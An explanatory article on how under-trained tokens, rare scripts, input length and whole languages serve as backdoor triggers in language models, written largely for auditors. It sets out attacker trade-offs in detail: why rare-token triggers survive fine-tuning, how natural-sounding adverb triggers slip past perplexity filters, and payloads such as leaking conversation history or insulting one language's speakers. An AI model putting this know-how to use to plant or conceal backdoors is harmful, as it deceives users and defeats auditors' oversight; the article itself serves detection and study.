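# Under-trained tokens and rare scripts as backdoor triggers in language models

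## How tokens end up under-trained, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. In a language model, the trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing, or an entry in the model's vocabulary that almost never appears in text. Large vocabularies hold many such entries, and some of them cause odd behaviour even in a model that nobody has tampered with. An auditor who finds an entry that causes odd behaviour therefore has to work out whether it is an accident of training or someone's deliberate work, which takes some knowledge of where these entries come from.

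### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which range from a single byte to a long word, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of the tokens' spelling. It uses each number to look up a row in a table of trainable parameters and passes the resulting vector to its layers, as *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) explains.

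Most current models get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which began as a method of data compression. Sennrich and colleagues adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Their algorithm starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats this for a chosen number of merges, which is the only setting. The final vocabulary is the starting symbols plus one new entry per merge.

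Suppose the sample contains only three words: "at" six times, "cat" five times and "zib", somebody's username, eight times. The pair a-t occurs eleven times, so "at" becomes the first new token. The pairs z-i and i-b occur eight times each. If the tie goes to z-i, "zi" is added next, followed by "zib" and then "cat". The vocabulary then has ten tokens, made up of the six original letters and the four merged tokens.

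The tokenizer stores its merges as an ordered list. *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (2016) describes how it then applies them, in order, to new text. When the text is "zib", the merges first produce "zi" and then "zib". The token "zi" stays in the vocabulary, but it now appears in the output only for words like "ziti". Byte-pair encoding leaves many of these intermediate tokens in the vocabulary.

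OpenAI's GPT-2 built its vocabulary up from bytes instead of characters. A byte has 256 possible values, and UTF-8, the standard text encoding, writes each character as one to four bytes. For example, the letter "a" takes one byte, the Japanese カ takes three and a cat emoji takes four (*Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken*, 2023). Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, point out that a vocabulary covering all Unicode characters would need more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. Starting from bytes takes 256 entries and lets the tokenizer encode any string. The researchers also barred merges across character categories, because otherwise "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" each took up a slot. GPT-2's final vocabulary had 50,257 tokens: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker.

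### SolidGoldMagikarp

Developers fix the vocabulary before training the model, and often build it from a different, smaller body of text. If "zib" was common in the tokenizer's sample but absent from the model's training text, its token still has a row in the table that no training example uses. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call such tokens under-trained, and reserve "untrained" for those with clear evidence that they never occurred in training.

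Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, then at the AI safety research programme SERI-MATS, came across the consequences by accident in early 2023. They were grouping GPT-2's tokens by the similarity of their vectors, and looked up the token nearest each group's centre to see what the group was about. The same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept turning up in groups they had nothing to do with. (The leading spaces are part of the tokens.) Many of these strings lay close to the centre of the entire vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports that ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

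They then put all 50,257 tokens through "please repeat this string" prompts on a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, with random sampling switched off. Most tokens came back intact. They ran the few thousand that didn't through ChatGPT in lists of fifty, which narrowed the set to 374. Of these, 241 were only awkward to repeat, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 produced stranger output. GPT-3's replies included claims that it couldn't hear the question, unrelated words, nonsense spelled out letter by letter, and insults. Its replies to the same prompt sometimes differed, which should not happen with sampling off. Under-trained tokens that visibly disrupt the output in this way are now called "glitch tokens".

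The effect also occurs in models without instruction tuning. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reports a follow-up test in which three such models saw examples of a string being copied and then had to copy a new one. The smallest GPT-2 copied 82 of 100 ordinary English words but only 18 of 85 anomalous tokens. The largest GPT-2 copied 43 of the anomalous tokens. GPT-J, a larger open model with the same vocabulary, copied all 100 words but only 17 of the anomalous tokens. The severity therefore varies between models that share a tokenizer.

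The strings have ordinary origins, which *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces. SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user active on r/counting, a forum whose members post ever-larger whole numbers. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the back end of a shopping site, and other tokens come from game logs and from a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons. Another r/counting user, davidjl123, had the most posts on that forum, with 163,477 according to Simon Willison, who noted in June 2023 that GPT-4 still misread " davidjl" as "jndl" or "jspb". Any string that repeats this often in the tokenizer's training sample will be merged into a token. Even a single document can supply enough repetitions. Land and Bartolo had access to the tokenizer data of StarCoder2, an open model for code, and traced several long tokens to one document that repeated a run of mock Latin to demonstrate the maximum length of a Java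 variable name.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered the mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's as a possible and partial explanation. Later evidence mostly supports it. *Glitch Token Catalog* counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found "EStreamFrame" in none of its 20,610 files and "catentry" in four. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on other data, have clearly more under-trained tokens than GPT-2 does. Their test flags " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same dataset, has very few under-trained tokens.

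Common tokens can also behave oddly. The token ".[" was on the 2023 list of weird tokens, yet it appears in 20,604 of those 20,610 files. The catalogue suggests that a common token can help so little in predicting what comes next that the model learns to ignore it. That is plausible, but it is one person's reading of GPT-2's behaviour. For an auditor, this means that a list of rare tokens and a list of badly behaved tokens will overlap heavily but not be identical.

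### What happens to the vectors of an unused token

A token has two vectors. The input embedding is the row that the model looks up when the token appears in the text. The model uses the output embedding when it scores every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. If a token never occurs in the training data, training affects its two vectors very differently.

Take the output side first. After processing a text, the model arrives at a vector h. The score of token i is the dot product of h with that token's output embedding uᵢ, and a standard function (the softmax) turns all the scores into probabilities pᵢ. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one training step changes the output embedding like this:

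uᵢ ← uᵢ − η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

Here yᵢ is 1 if token i was the next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from h. The push weakens as the model gives the token less probability. All the unused tokens receive much the same pushes, so their vectors move together, away from the model's average output. Land and Bartolo use that shared direction to find them.

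The input embedding eᵢ gets no such treatment. It enters the calculation only when the token is in the text, so for an unused token the gradient is exactly zero. The one force left is weight decay, a routine that shrinks parameters by a tiny fraction at each step:

eᵢ ← (1 − ηλ) eᵢ

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting λ of 0.1, the vector shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without decay, it stays at its random starting value. Land and Bartolo found both outcomes in OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first version applied no weight decay, while version 1.7 did and has near-zero input embeddings for its untrained tokens. GPT-NeoX decays only the rows that a training batch uses, so its unused rows keep low but non-zero values.

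This also partly explains a puzzle from 2023. The anomalous tokens lay unusually close to the centre of the vocabulary in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, but unusually far from it in the largest GPT-2. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the tokens' vectors had stayed close to their starting values, and that those values differed between models.

Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, tie the embeddings, meaning that they use the same vector for a token's input and output. In such a model, training does change an unused token's vector, but only through updates from the output side. With or without tying, the rest of the network has never been trained on that vector as an input, so no training example has taught the model how to respond when the token appears.

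### Four cases of rarity

An auditor who says "rare tokens" may mean any of four things, and a check that works for one can be useless for another.

The simplest case is an under-trained whole token, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J, which anyone can produce by typing the string. This category also includes intermediate tokens that byte-pair encoding creates while building longer ones. For example, " practition" is a GPT-2 token, but " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, so the shorter one is used only for misspellings and words broken across lines. *Glitch Token Catalog* found it in 13 files.

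An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never produces from text. One can test a token by converting it to its string, tokenizing the string, and checking whether the result is the same token. Failures usually indicate a configuration error or a conflict between learned tokens and manually added ones. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models, all of them clearly untrained. An attacker can use an unreachable token only by sending token IDs directly to the model, not by typing text. Some unreachable tokens have still been trained. OLMo's tokenizer has over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and token counts show that many of them appeared in training, apparently because a software update changed how the tokenizer splits text.

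Reserved special tokens are entries that developers add by hand, such as markers for the start of a text, padding for short inputs, and spare slots for later fine-tuning. Many are left untrained on purpose. The start-of-text marker falls in between, because it appears constantly in the model's input but the model never has to predict it. Some placeholders that should be untrained have received training, probably because code repositories and guides to language models contain them as ordinary text. A legitimate fine-tune may also use a spare slot, which changes the slot's vectors.

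Text in a rare script can be rare even when none of its individual tokens is. Limbu, a language of eastern Nepal and Sikkim, has its own alphabet. Its letter *ka* is U+1901 in Unicode, which UTF-8 encodes as three bytes, E1 A4 81 in hexadecimal. A byte-level tokenizer whose sample held too little Limbu to learn any merges uses three tokens for that letter and 18 for a six-letter word, which is the maximum. A tokenizer that had merged E1 with A4, the first two bytes of most Limbu characters, would need 12 tokens for the word, and one with a token for every letter would need six.

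None of the three bytes is rare. E1 is also the first byte of many Vietnamese letters and of every letter in the Georgian alphabet. The pair A4 81 ends a character in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. That character is encoded as E0 A4 81, so it differs from the Limbu letter only in its first byte. Each byte's token may therefore be well trained even if the full sequence almost never appeared in the training data. An audit that checks the vocabulary one token at a time will find nothing wrong with E1, A4 or 81.

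Byte tokens may be well trained, but this depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer with many Hindi merges absorbs those bytes into larger tokens, so the single-byte tokens get less training. Land and Bartolo found under-trained fragments in byte-level vocabularies. They also found that one Limbu character has its own token in Mistral's vocabulary, and that this token is among the most under-trained there. An auditor can therefore find that the same script produces an under-trained token in one model and a rare sequence of adequately trained tokens in another.

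Whether a script counts as rare depends on the text sample used to build the tokenizer, and only loosely on how many people write the script. *Glitch Token Catalog* notes that GPT-2's tokenizer splits the full-width comma, one of the most common marks in Chinese, into three tokens, and some Cyrillic letters into more than one. Because these counts differ between tokenizers, an auditor has to run sample text through the suspect model's own tokenizer.

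### The parts of a backdoor

A backdoor is a behavior that someone deliberately plants in a model, unlike the glitches described so far, which are accidental. For instance, a prankster could slip extra question-and-answer pairs into the fine-tuning data of a general-knowledge chatbot. Each added question contains the string "zib", and each answer is correct but ends with the word "quack". After training, the chatbot answers normally unless a user writes "zib", in which case it adds "quack" to its answer. The string "zib" is called the trigger, and the added "quack" is called the payload.

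Two numbers measure how well the prank worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If 190 of 200 questions containing "zib" end in a quack, it is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the chatbot gets 460 of 500 ordinary questions right, its clean accuracy is 92%, which has to be compared with the score of the same chatbot trained without the extra examples. If that score is 92.4%, users won't notice the difference. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) calls clean accuracy "benign accuracy", and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) calls it "clean sample accuracy".

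The attack success rate can mislead on its own, since a model that gave the attacker's chosen output for every input, with or without the trigger, would score 100%. This mistake is easier to make with classifiers, which much of the research literature uses. In the standard example, which Liu and colleagues use, a model sorts reviews into positive and negative, and the trigger "cf" makes it answer "negative". A fair count excludes reviews that were already negative, because the model should label those negative even without the trigger.

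According to Liu and colleagues, triggers are often rare features of text. This suits attackers because a string that users never type will not set off the payload by accident. The survey covers rare words and set phrases, as well as subtler triggers such as a particular sentence structure, a biblical style, or mentions of events after a certain date. A whole language can also be a trigger. Attackers do not always need to poison training data. Someone with access to the weights can edit a small fraction of them directly, or publish a malicious add-on (an "adaptor") that users download and attach to a clean model.

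Glitch tokens can look like backdoors. In early 2023, the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" reliably made ChatGPT say "distribute" but did not affect its other conversations. By behaviour alone, the string is a trigger and "distribute" is its payload, with a high attack success rate. Strange output on a rare token is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the auditor has something to compare it with.

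### What the auditor may hold

How much an auditor can compare depends on their access. The checks that follow require at least the suspect model's weights and tokenizer. With these, the auditor can read both embedding tables, run the model on any input, and record its internal activations. But the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone whether an unusual token vector dates from the original training or a recent fine-tune.

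A reference model fills much of that gap. This is a trusted model, usually the base from which the suspect was fine-tuned. If the base also answers "distribute", the fine-tune did not introduce the quirk. If the tokenizers match, the auditor can also subtract one embedding table from the other row by row. Researchers often assume that such a model exists. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe defences that blend the suspect's weights with those of its pre-trained version, or of another model from the same source. All of this depends on the base being clean. A backdoor planted before the base was released would be in both models, so the subtraction would cancel it out.

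Some auditors will also have clean fine-tunes of the same base model, which show how far a row moves without a backdoor. Suppose the row for an obscure token moved by 0.3 between the base and the suspect model. The token deserves a closer look if that row never moved by more than 0.02 in ten clean fine-tunes, but probably not if it moved by about 0.3 in all ten because the token marks the start of a chat message.

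## Why a rare token is an effective trigger, and what it costs the attacker

An attacker can choose almost any trigger for a backdoor, and researchers give three reasons to choose a string that hardly anyone types. Ordinary users will seldom set off the payload by accident. The model should lose little accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the string has no other use that the new behaviour could disrupt. And if a customer later fine-tunes the model, their data will probably not contain the trigger, so the training has little chance of erasing the backdoor. Some evidence supports all three claims, but most of it comes from strings that are merely uncommon. An attacker can also get much of the same benefit from an ordinary word.

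### Firing on the trigger and nowhere else

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, point out that a common word like "the" would set off the payload in unrelated text, making the attack easy to notice. Suppose a chatbot that answers a million messages a day has a backdoor that makes it say "quack". If the trigger appears in one message in 10,000, about a hundred users a day will see "quack" for no apparent reason. A trigger that appears in one message in a billion would set off the backdoor about once every three years.

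This only works if the model has learned to respond to the trigger itself and not to something broader. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test with under-trained tokens, though it used them to fingerprint models, not to attack them. A fingerprint is a secret input and output that a developer trains into a model to recognise copies of it later. Cai, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about seven billion parameters to answer a run of 11 to 15 under-trained tokens with a fixed run of five others. This has the same structure as a backdoor, with the secret input as the trigger and the fixed output as the payload. They chose the tokens from the 2% of the vocabulary that looked least trained by Land and Bartolo's method. Because that cutoff is a fixed percentage, some of the chosen tokens may have had adequate training.

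All four models learned the fingerprint. When Cai and colleagues picked tokens at random from the whole vocabulary instead, only two did. They suggest that attaching a new output to a token is harder when the model has already learned that token well. They used one fingerprint per model, so each result is a single success or failure.

They then gave each model 500 random sequences of 11 to 15 tokens. The table shows the percentage of sequences that did not produce the secret output, so 100% is ideal.

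| Fingerprint | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | AmberChat | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Under-trained tokens with chat text around them | 76.2% | not learned | 55.6% | 83.0% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | not learned | 60.0% | not learned |
| Chinese and Japanese characters with arbitrary tokens | 0.0% | 100% | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| Earlier fingerprinting method | 34.4% | 16.6% | 75.2% | 100% |

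With random tokens as the fingerprint, Llama-2 gave the secret output for 463 of the 500 sequences. It had apparently learned to respond to almost any jumble of tokens. The training data consisted of a single pair repeated many times, with no ordinary examples to narrow the trigger. With under-trained tokens, false alarms fell to 28. In Vicuna, however, the fingerprint with Chinese and Japanese characters never fired by mistake, while the under-trained one did 14 times.

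Nobody types random token sequences, so these figures are a poor guide to how often users would set off a backdoor by accident. They are more useful to an auditor, who may be able to activate one without guessing the exact trigger, because a model can respond to inputs well beyond the string its trainer intended.

### Damage to ordinary behaviour

A trigger that also occurs in ordinary text gives the model conflicting examples. Suppose a review classifier trains on 10,000 reviews, and an attacker has added the word "frankly" to 100 of them and labelled them all negative. If "frankly" also appears in 100 genuine positive reviews, half of the training examples with the word are labelled negative and half positive. The model can't rely on the word as a trigger without misjudging the genuine reviews. If the attacker instead uses "zib", which no other review contains, every example with the trigger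 is labelled negative.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, work out a general version of this argument. They treat each input as a point in space and the trigger as a fixed shift that the attacker adds to a share ρ of the training points, along with the target label. For a trigger that is long enough, they prove two bounds:

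error on clean inputs ≤ r / (1 − ρ) + C (h / (1 − ρ))^α

error on triggered inputs ≤ r / ρ + C (h / ρ)^α

Here r is the model's error in learning the poisoned dataset as a whole, and C and α are constants that depend on the error measure. The important quantity is h, the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. More training data usually reduces r but does not change h. To reduce h, the attacker needs a longer trigger or a direction in which clean inputs vary little. If clean inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, a trigger of length 4 gives an h of about 0.32, and a trigger of length 12 gives about 0.003.

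When clean inputs do not vary at all in the trigger's direction, h is zero, and Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any length succeeds. An unused token comes close to this case. If each text is represented by how many times it contains each vocabulary entry, the count for an unused token is zero in every clean text, so adding the token once moves the text in a direction in which clean texts do not vary. This is only an analogy, because Wang and colleagues do not discuss under-trained tokens and a language model's response to a token depends on much more than a count. Still, it suggests why an unused token should be a nearly ideal trigger.

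Their experiments give mixed support for the claim about clean inputs. In a simulation with 100 training points, the trigger's direction greatly affected the error on triggered inputs, but the error on clean inputs stayed fairly stable. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the trigger was a small square patch. Raising its pixel value from 3 to 30 (out of 255) increased clean accuracy from 89% to 99% and accuracy on triggered images from 91% to 99%.

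For text, Kurita and colleagues provide the older evidence. They considered an attacker who publishes a poisoned copy of BERT, a popular language model at the time, which a victim then downloads and fine-tunes as a classifier. The triggers were "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which appears fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books. Their most effective method reduced the conflict between the poisoning and the victim's later training, and initialized the trigger words with vectors typical of the attacker's chosen class. The table gives this method's results after the victim's fine-tuning, when the attacker knew the victim's dataset. The flip rate is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

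| Task | Flip rate | Flip rate, unpoisoned model | Clean score | Clean score, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 4.2% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Offensive posts | 100% | 7.3% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Spam emails | 57.8% | 0.4% | 98.8 | 99.0 |

The clean score is accuracy for the reviews. For the other two tasks it is macro F1, which averages performance over the classes. The attack lowered the clean score by less than one point on each task. It worked less well on spam, which Kurita and colleagues attribute to how obvious the spam emails were.

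The small loss in clean accuracy may have little to do with the trigger's rarity. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, including Airbnb and Nvidia, the flip rate on film reviews was again 100% and clean accuracy was 92%. In *TrojFM*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately avoided rare words and used "invariably", "literally" and "quasi" as triggers. They changed only the trigger word's input embedding, which is less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. They aimed to make the model give much the same output for every text containing the trigger, but the attacker could not choose that output.

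In four models with 8 billion to 141 billion parameters, 86% to 94% of triggered film reviews received the same label. A clean model would give that label to about 50% of an evenly split set of reviews, so the trigger changed fewer labels than those figures suggest. Accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The largest loss that Nie and colleagues measured on general text was in Llama-3-70B, whose accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text dropped from 65.6% to 61.3%. They acknowledge that a trigger whose tokens recur in clean text will somewhat harm normal performance.

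If an attacker changes the vector for "quasi", the damage falls on people who use the word. Average accuracy can hide this harm, because few test inputs contain "quasi". An under-trained token has almost no such users, which is an advantage for the attacker, but a standard benchmark would barely show the difference. Cai and colleagues report minimal changes on two benchmarks after training a model on fingerprints that use under-trained tokens.

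### Surviving later fine-tuning

Suppose a customer fine-tunes the quacking chatbot on support emails, none of which contains the token "zib". In a model with untied embeddings, the input embedding of "zib" then gets no gradient, just like that of an unused token in pre-training, and only weight decay changes it. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.1, the share of the vector left after 10,000 steps is

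(1 − 0.00002 × 0.1)^10,000 ≈ 0.98

The vector keeps about 98% of its length, and its direction doesn't change. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero over the run, as it often does, the vector keeps about 99%. In the earlier pre-training example, only 5% remained, because that run was ten times as long and its learning rate was 15 times as high.

Kurita and colleagues relied on this effect when they chose uncommon trigger words, whose embeddings they expected to receive gradients close to zero. But the token only has to be missing from the fine-tuning data, even if it is common everywhere else. "Airbnb" and "Nvidia" rarely come up in film reviews, and those triggers survived fine-tuning as well as "cf" did. An under-trained token is the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know what the customer's data will contain.

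The backdoor also depends on the later layers, which turn the trigger's vector into the payload. Those layers process every email in the customer's data, so fine-tuning changes them at each step whether or not "zib" appears. Tests by Kurita and colleagues suggest that these changes can weaken the backdoor. When they raised the victim's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the flip rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 65%. When they instead added a small amount of weight decay, it stayed at 100%. The trigger words were rare in the reviews, so the drop probably came from changes in the other layers. Kurita and colleagues suggest a high learning rate as a defence, but it lowered clean accuracy to about 90% and doesn't always work. On the offensive posts, the flip rate stayed at 100% with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

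Some backdoors may survive fine-tuning because they use parts of the model that it is unlikely to change much. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models with planted triggers that switch the output language. They ranked attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, by their importance to the trigger and, separately, to the model's normal choice of language. The two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, depending on model size. A customer who wants the model to keep writing in the right language will not want fine-tuning to damage those shared heads.

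TrojFM is an extreme version of this, because it leaves every layer above the embedding unchanged. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their three largest backdoored models on clean data and measured the attack on film reviews again. The share of triggered reviews given the same label fell from 91.5% to 90.9% in Llama-2-70B, from 86.4% to 84.5% in Llama-3-70B and from 89.3% to 84.1% in the Mistral model. The drops may be small because the clean data rarely contained the three trigger words, so fine-tuning hardly changed their vectors.

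The trigger is less protected in a model with tied embeddings, because updates from the output side reach the token's vector even when the token is absent from the text. Under plain gradient descent these updates are usually tiny. But most fine-tuning uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradients by their recent size, so a small gradient with a consistent direction can move each coordinate by roughly the full learning rate at every step. Over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, that could add up to 0.2 per coordinate, enough to change the vector substantially. The vector will move less if the gradients vary in direction or are so tiny that the small constant in Adam's denominator suppresses them. Kurita and colleagues' results can't show how much the vector moves in this case, because a classifier built on BERT scores a few labels rather than the whole vocabulary.

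Cai and colleagues directly tested whether a fingerprint based on under-trained tokens survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the fingerprinted Llama-2 separately on four datasets: school maths problems, written instructions, chat logs and a multilingual collection. The fingerprint still worked after each run, which they record as 100% persistence. They report that it also survived in Vicuna and AmberChat but give no figures. They do not report a result for Gemma, the only one of their four models with tied embeddings.

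They attribute the persistence to how rarely fine-tuning data uses such tokens. The experiment can't confirm this, because their tables give no persistence figures for the fingerprints made from other tokens, and they describe the persistence of all the methods as good. Any fingerprint might have survived the same fine-tuning.

Rarity can even make a backdoor less likely to survive distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the outputs of the backdoored one. If the trigger never appears in the texts used for distillation, the new model gets no examples of the payload to copy. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors designed to survive distillation, and its triggers are tokens that recur in ordinary datasets. One of them, "python", is frequent in both a collection of chat logs and a collection of code.

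### What gives a rare trigger away

The most obvious drawback for the attacker is that a rare token looks out of place in ordinary text. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger word into each film review, but 30 into each spam email. The emails averaged 328 words, so anyone who read one would notice the triggers.

Software can also detect a rare token by its effect on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. If a sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Inserting a token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 53, assuming the other probabilities stay the same. Inserting an adverb with a probability of one in a thousand raises it only to about 29. A filter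 that deletes any token that raises the perplexity by more than 15 would remove the rare token and keep the adverb.

Under-trained tokens should be especially easy to catch with a filter that flags improbable text, since pre-training pushes their predicted probability towards zero. A filter built on a model with a different tokenizer would split the string into more familiar pieces, but the sequence of pieces would usually still be improbable.

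Nie and colleagues tested ONION, a widely cited filter of this type, against their adverb triggers. They had asked GPT-4 to work the adverbs into sentences naturally, and the filter had little effect. In Llama-2-70B, the share of triggered film reviews with the same label fell from 91.5% to 85.7%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 91.3% to 84.5%. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, the attack still worked on 95.9% of the reviews after one pass of ONION and on 75.9% after three. By the third pass, clean accuracy had dropped from 86.8% to 75.3%, and more than three quarters of the tokens that the filter removed were harmless. An under-trained token should be easier to catch than an adverb, but this experiment did not include one. Harmless deletions would be a problem in either case, because usernames, product codes and program code all contain strings to which a language model assigns low probability.

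Rare triggers are also fragile. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a single token only with its leading space. If a website trims the space or changes a capital letter, the tokenizer produces different tokens, and the input no longer contains the trigger the model learned.

An auditor with the weights has a further advantage, because the embedding table lists every token that could serve as a one-token trigger. TrojFM changes only the trigger's own row, so subtracting a clean reference model's table leaves zeros in every other row. TrojFM needs the fewest changes of these attacks, but this makes it among the easiest to find by comparison. Further fine-tuning would make the trigger harder to identify by changing other rows. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) reports that training only the embedding layer on poisoned data also makes the embeddings of trigger tokens stand out, although its tests did not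 cover newer large models.

Kurita and colleagues also found a way to search for triggers by their behaviour. They inserted every word in the vocabulary into sample texts, measured its flip rate, and plotted that rate against the word's frequency. For the film reviews and the offensive posts, the triggers clustered visibly among rare words with very high flip rates. The spam triggers were harder to separate because they worked less often. They expected that detecting triggers made of several words would require more sophisticated methods.

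### Triggers with no strange text

Because nobody types the trigger string by accident, the attacker has to get it into the model's input. This is easy if the attacker can send messages to the model, and much harder if the aim is to harm other users during their own conversations. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using input length as the trigger.

Language models need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The length of an input therefore affects the model's internal calculations, and training can attach a payload to it. Wen and colleagues describe three versions of this trigger, in which the payload appears when the input exceeds a certain number of tokens, falls within a range of lengths, or has one exact length. As few as 90 poisoned training examples planted a reliable backdoor. In follow-up tests,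 the model responded to the relative positions of the tokens, not to padding or the physical length of the sequence.

In one demonstration, an ordinary conversation triggered the backdoor just by growing long enough, and the model produced a fake email command containing the conversation history. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, this worked in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens, and still in around 40% after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A length trigger has no embedding row of its own that fine-tuning could leave untouched, so a backdoor can partly survive without that protection. The 40% isn't directly comparable with Cai and colleagues' 100%, because the models, payloads and training differed.

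A length trigger has no token for a text filter to remove or for a search for unusual token vectors to find. But the attacker gives up control over who activates it. Anyone with a long enough conversation can do so, which suits an attacker who wants to steal data from strangers but also makes discovery more likely. An exact length is more selective, but the attacker then has to know the tokenizer and prompt format precisely. Help Net Security notes that auditors can look for the effect by asking the same question at different lengths.

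Wen and colleagues also built backdoors that need both a particular piece of text and a particular length. An auditor who tries the right token only in short prompts could miss such a backdoor.

### Public cases

Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a released model contains a backdoor triggered by an under-trained token that an attacker chose. This is based on a brief search of research papers, which could easily have missed a news report or a company's disclosure. A trigger that users never type is also hard to discover, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

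Gaperon is the nearest example of a hidden attack, since its triggers entered the models during pre-training, but Lasnier and colleagues were studying triggers they already knew about. Cai and colleagues fingerprinted models with triggers made of under-trained tokens, which is a harmless use. Their code is public, and a developer could use the same method to mark a commercial model. An auditor who finds such a trigger may therefore have found a proof of ownership.

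## Triggers made of rare scripts or whole languages

Most triggers described so far are short strings or words placed inside ordinary text. An attacker can also use a fixed phrase in another language, or make the language of the whole message the trigger. The choice of trigger affects how often the payload appears by accident and who sees it.

### How often each design fires, and for whom

Some rare strings turn up by chance more often than others. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports how often possible trigger words appear in several chat datasets. The word "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, has a frequency of 0.000042 in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. If that is the share of messages containing the word, a chatbot that receives a million messages a day would receive about 42 with the word in them. An under-trained token should be rarer still. Apart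 from these accidental triggers, the payload reaches only the attacker and people whose input the attacker can tamper with.

A fixed phrase can be extremely rare even if its tokens are well trained. "Carpe diem" would be a poor trigger because people quote it, but an attacker can combine three Latin words that nobody has put together before. People would then almost never use the trigger by accident, and the backdoor would affect the same people as one triggered by a rare string.

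A language trigger can fire far more often than a rare string. If German is the trigger and 2% of the chatbot's million daily messages are in German, the payload appears 20,000 times a day. Most of these users are the people the attacker wanted to reach, and the accidental victims are learners, translators and anyone who pastes in a German document. So many activations make discovery likely, but a language that few people use online would produce far fewer. A rare script could therefore trigger the payload as seldom as a rare string does, in messages that look normal to the people who wrote them.

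### The input language as the trigger

In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a provider who publishes a poisoned model to harm speakers of one language. Their basic attack translates some of a task's training examples, usually 5%, into that language and replaces their answers with the payload.

They first trained two models, a multilingual version of BERT and Llama-3.1-8B, to sort film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic. They tested German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Korean separately as triggers. The attack success rate was always between 96.2% and 99.9%, and clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. Arabic had the lowest success rate on both tasks, but only by a few points.

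The results were less consistent when the model had to write an answer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models of seven to nine billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with German, French and Italian as triggers. The payload was either an insult to the language's speakers or a fixed wrong answer. Their abstract reports a success rate above 90%, but only 46 of the 72 combinations of model, question set, language and payload reached that level. On school science questions, one model, GLM-4-9B, produced the payload for 26% to 63% of triggered inputs. Clean accuracy ranged from 8 points below that of the unpoisoned models to 9 points above it, so any loss caused by the backdoor is hard to separate from other variation.

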